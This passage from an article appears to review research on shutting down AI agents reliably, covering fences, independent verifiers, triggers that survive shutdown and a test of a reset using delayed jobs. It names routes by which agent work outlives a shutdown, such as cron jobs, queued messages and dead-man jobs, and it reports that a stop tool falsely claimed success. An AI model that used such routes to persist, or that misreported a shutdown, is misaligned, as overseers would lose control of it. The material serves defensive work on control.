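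This order is awkward in an emergency because disconnecting the agent's sandbox immediately may prevent more harm but also cuts off the signal. If the operator knows about the trigger, the operator's own software could send the signal while someone disables the job. Otherwise, stopping visible harm should usually come first. A fence provides some protection against unknown triggers because it can refuse the new job's actions whenever they start, as long as those actions pass through the fence and it can connect them to the old run.

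After the shutdown, an independent verifier checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining permissions. It collects its own evidence, and neither the agent nor the shutdown software can change its criteria or records. For example, it would have read the system's process list and found that Claude Code's stop tool had falsely reported success.

The verifier can be a fairly simple program. Lu points out that checking whether a process is running is much easier than doing the agent's task, so ordinary software can do this check even for a very capable agent. A successful check confirms only the conditions on the verifier's list. If the record of the agent's work is incomplete, the controller may also have to stop unrelated tasks to be safe.

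### How far anyone has tried these methods

None of the four papers reports a trial on a company's live systems. Khan came closest to ordinary use by testing released versions of popular frameworks, but most of the actions in those tests were log entries. Khan has published SoundGate as an installable package, and the paper describes version 0.1.0.

Zhu and Wang ran their tests without contacting any outside service. They describe what a real service would have to provide, including a fence, a list of pending work and signed evidence. Existing protocols offer only part of this. In MCP and A2A (a protocol for communication between agents), a cancellation is only a request.

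Liu and colleagues used real LangGraph software with workflows made for the test. They also examined the code of 28 applications by other developers and found steps with more than one predecessor in 31 of 47 workflow diagrams. This suggests that shared work is common, although the diagrams don't show who authorised each step. Lu describes designs but reports no experiments.

Some of the parts are already in regular use. AWS's "Revoke active sessions" button works much like a fence against an old epoch, and OpenAI's Control Room is a fence around its models, but each works within one company's service. It is harder to get evidence from several companies at once, which an operator would need in a case like the server purchase.

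Until services provide that evidence, an operator can test its own reset with harmless delayed actions. Before an agent starts real work, the operator could set up a slow tool call, a cron job, a queued message and a job that runs if the agent stops checking in, each of which writes a line to a test log. The operator then carries out the reset and waits until after all four were due to run. Any line that appears after the reset shows a route that still needs a fence or a clean-up step.
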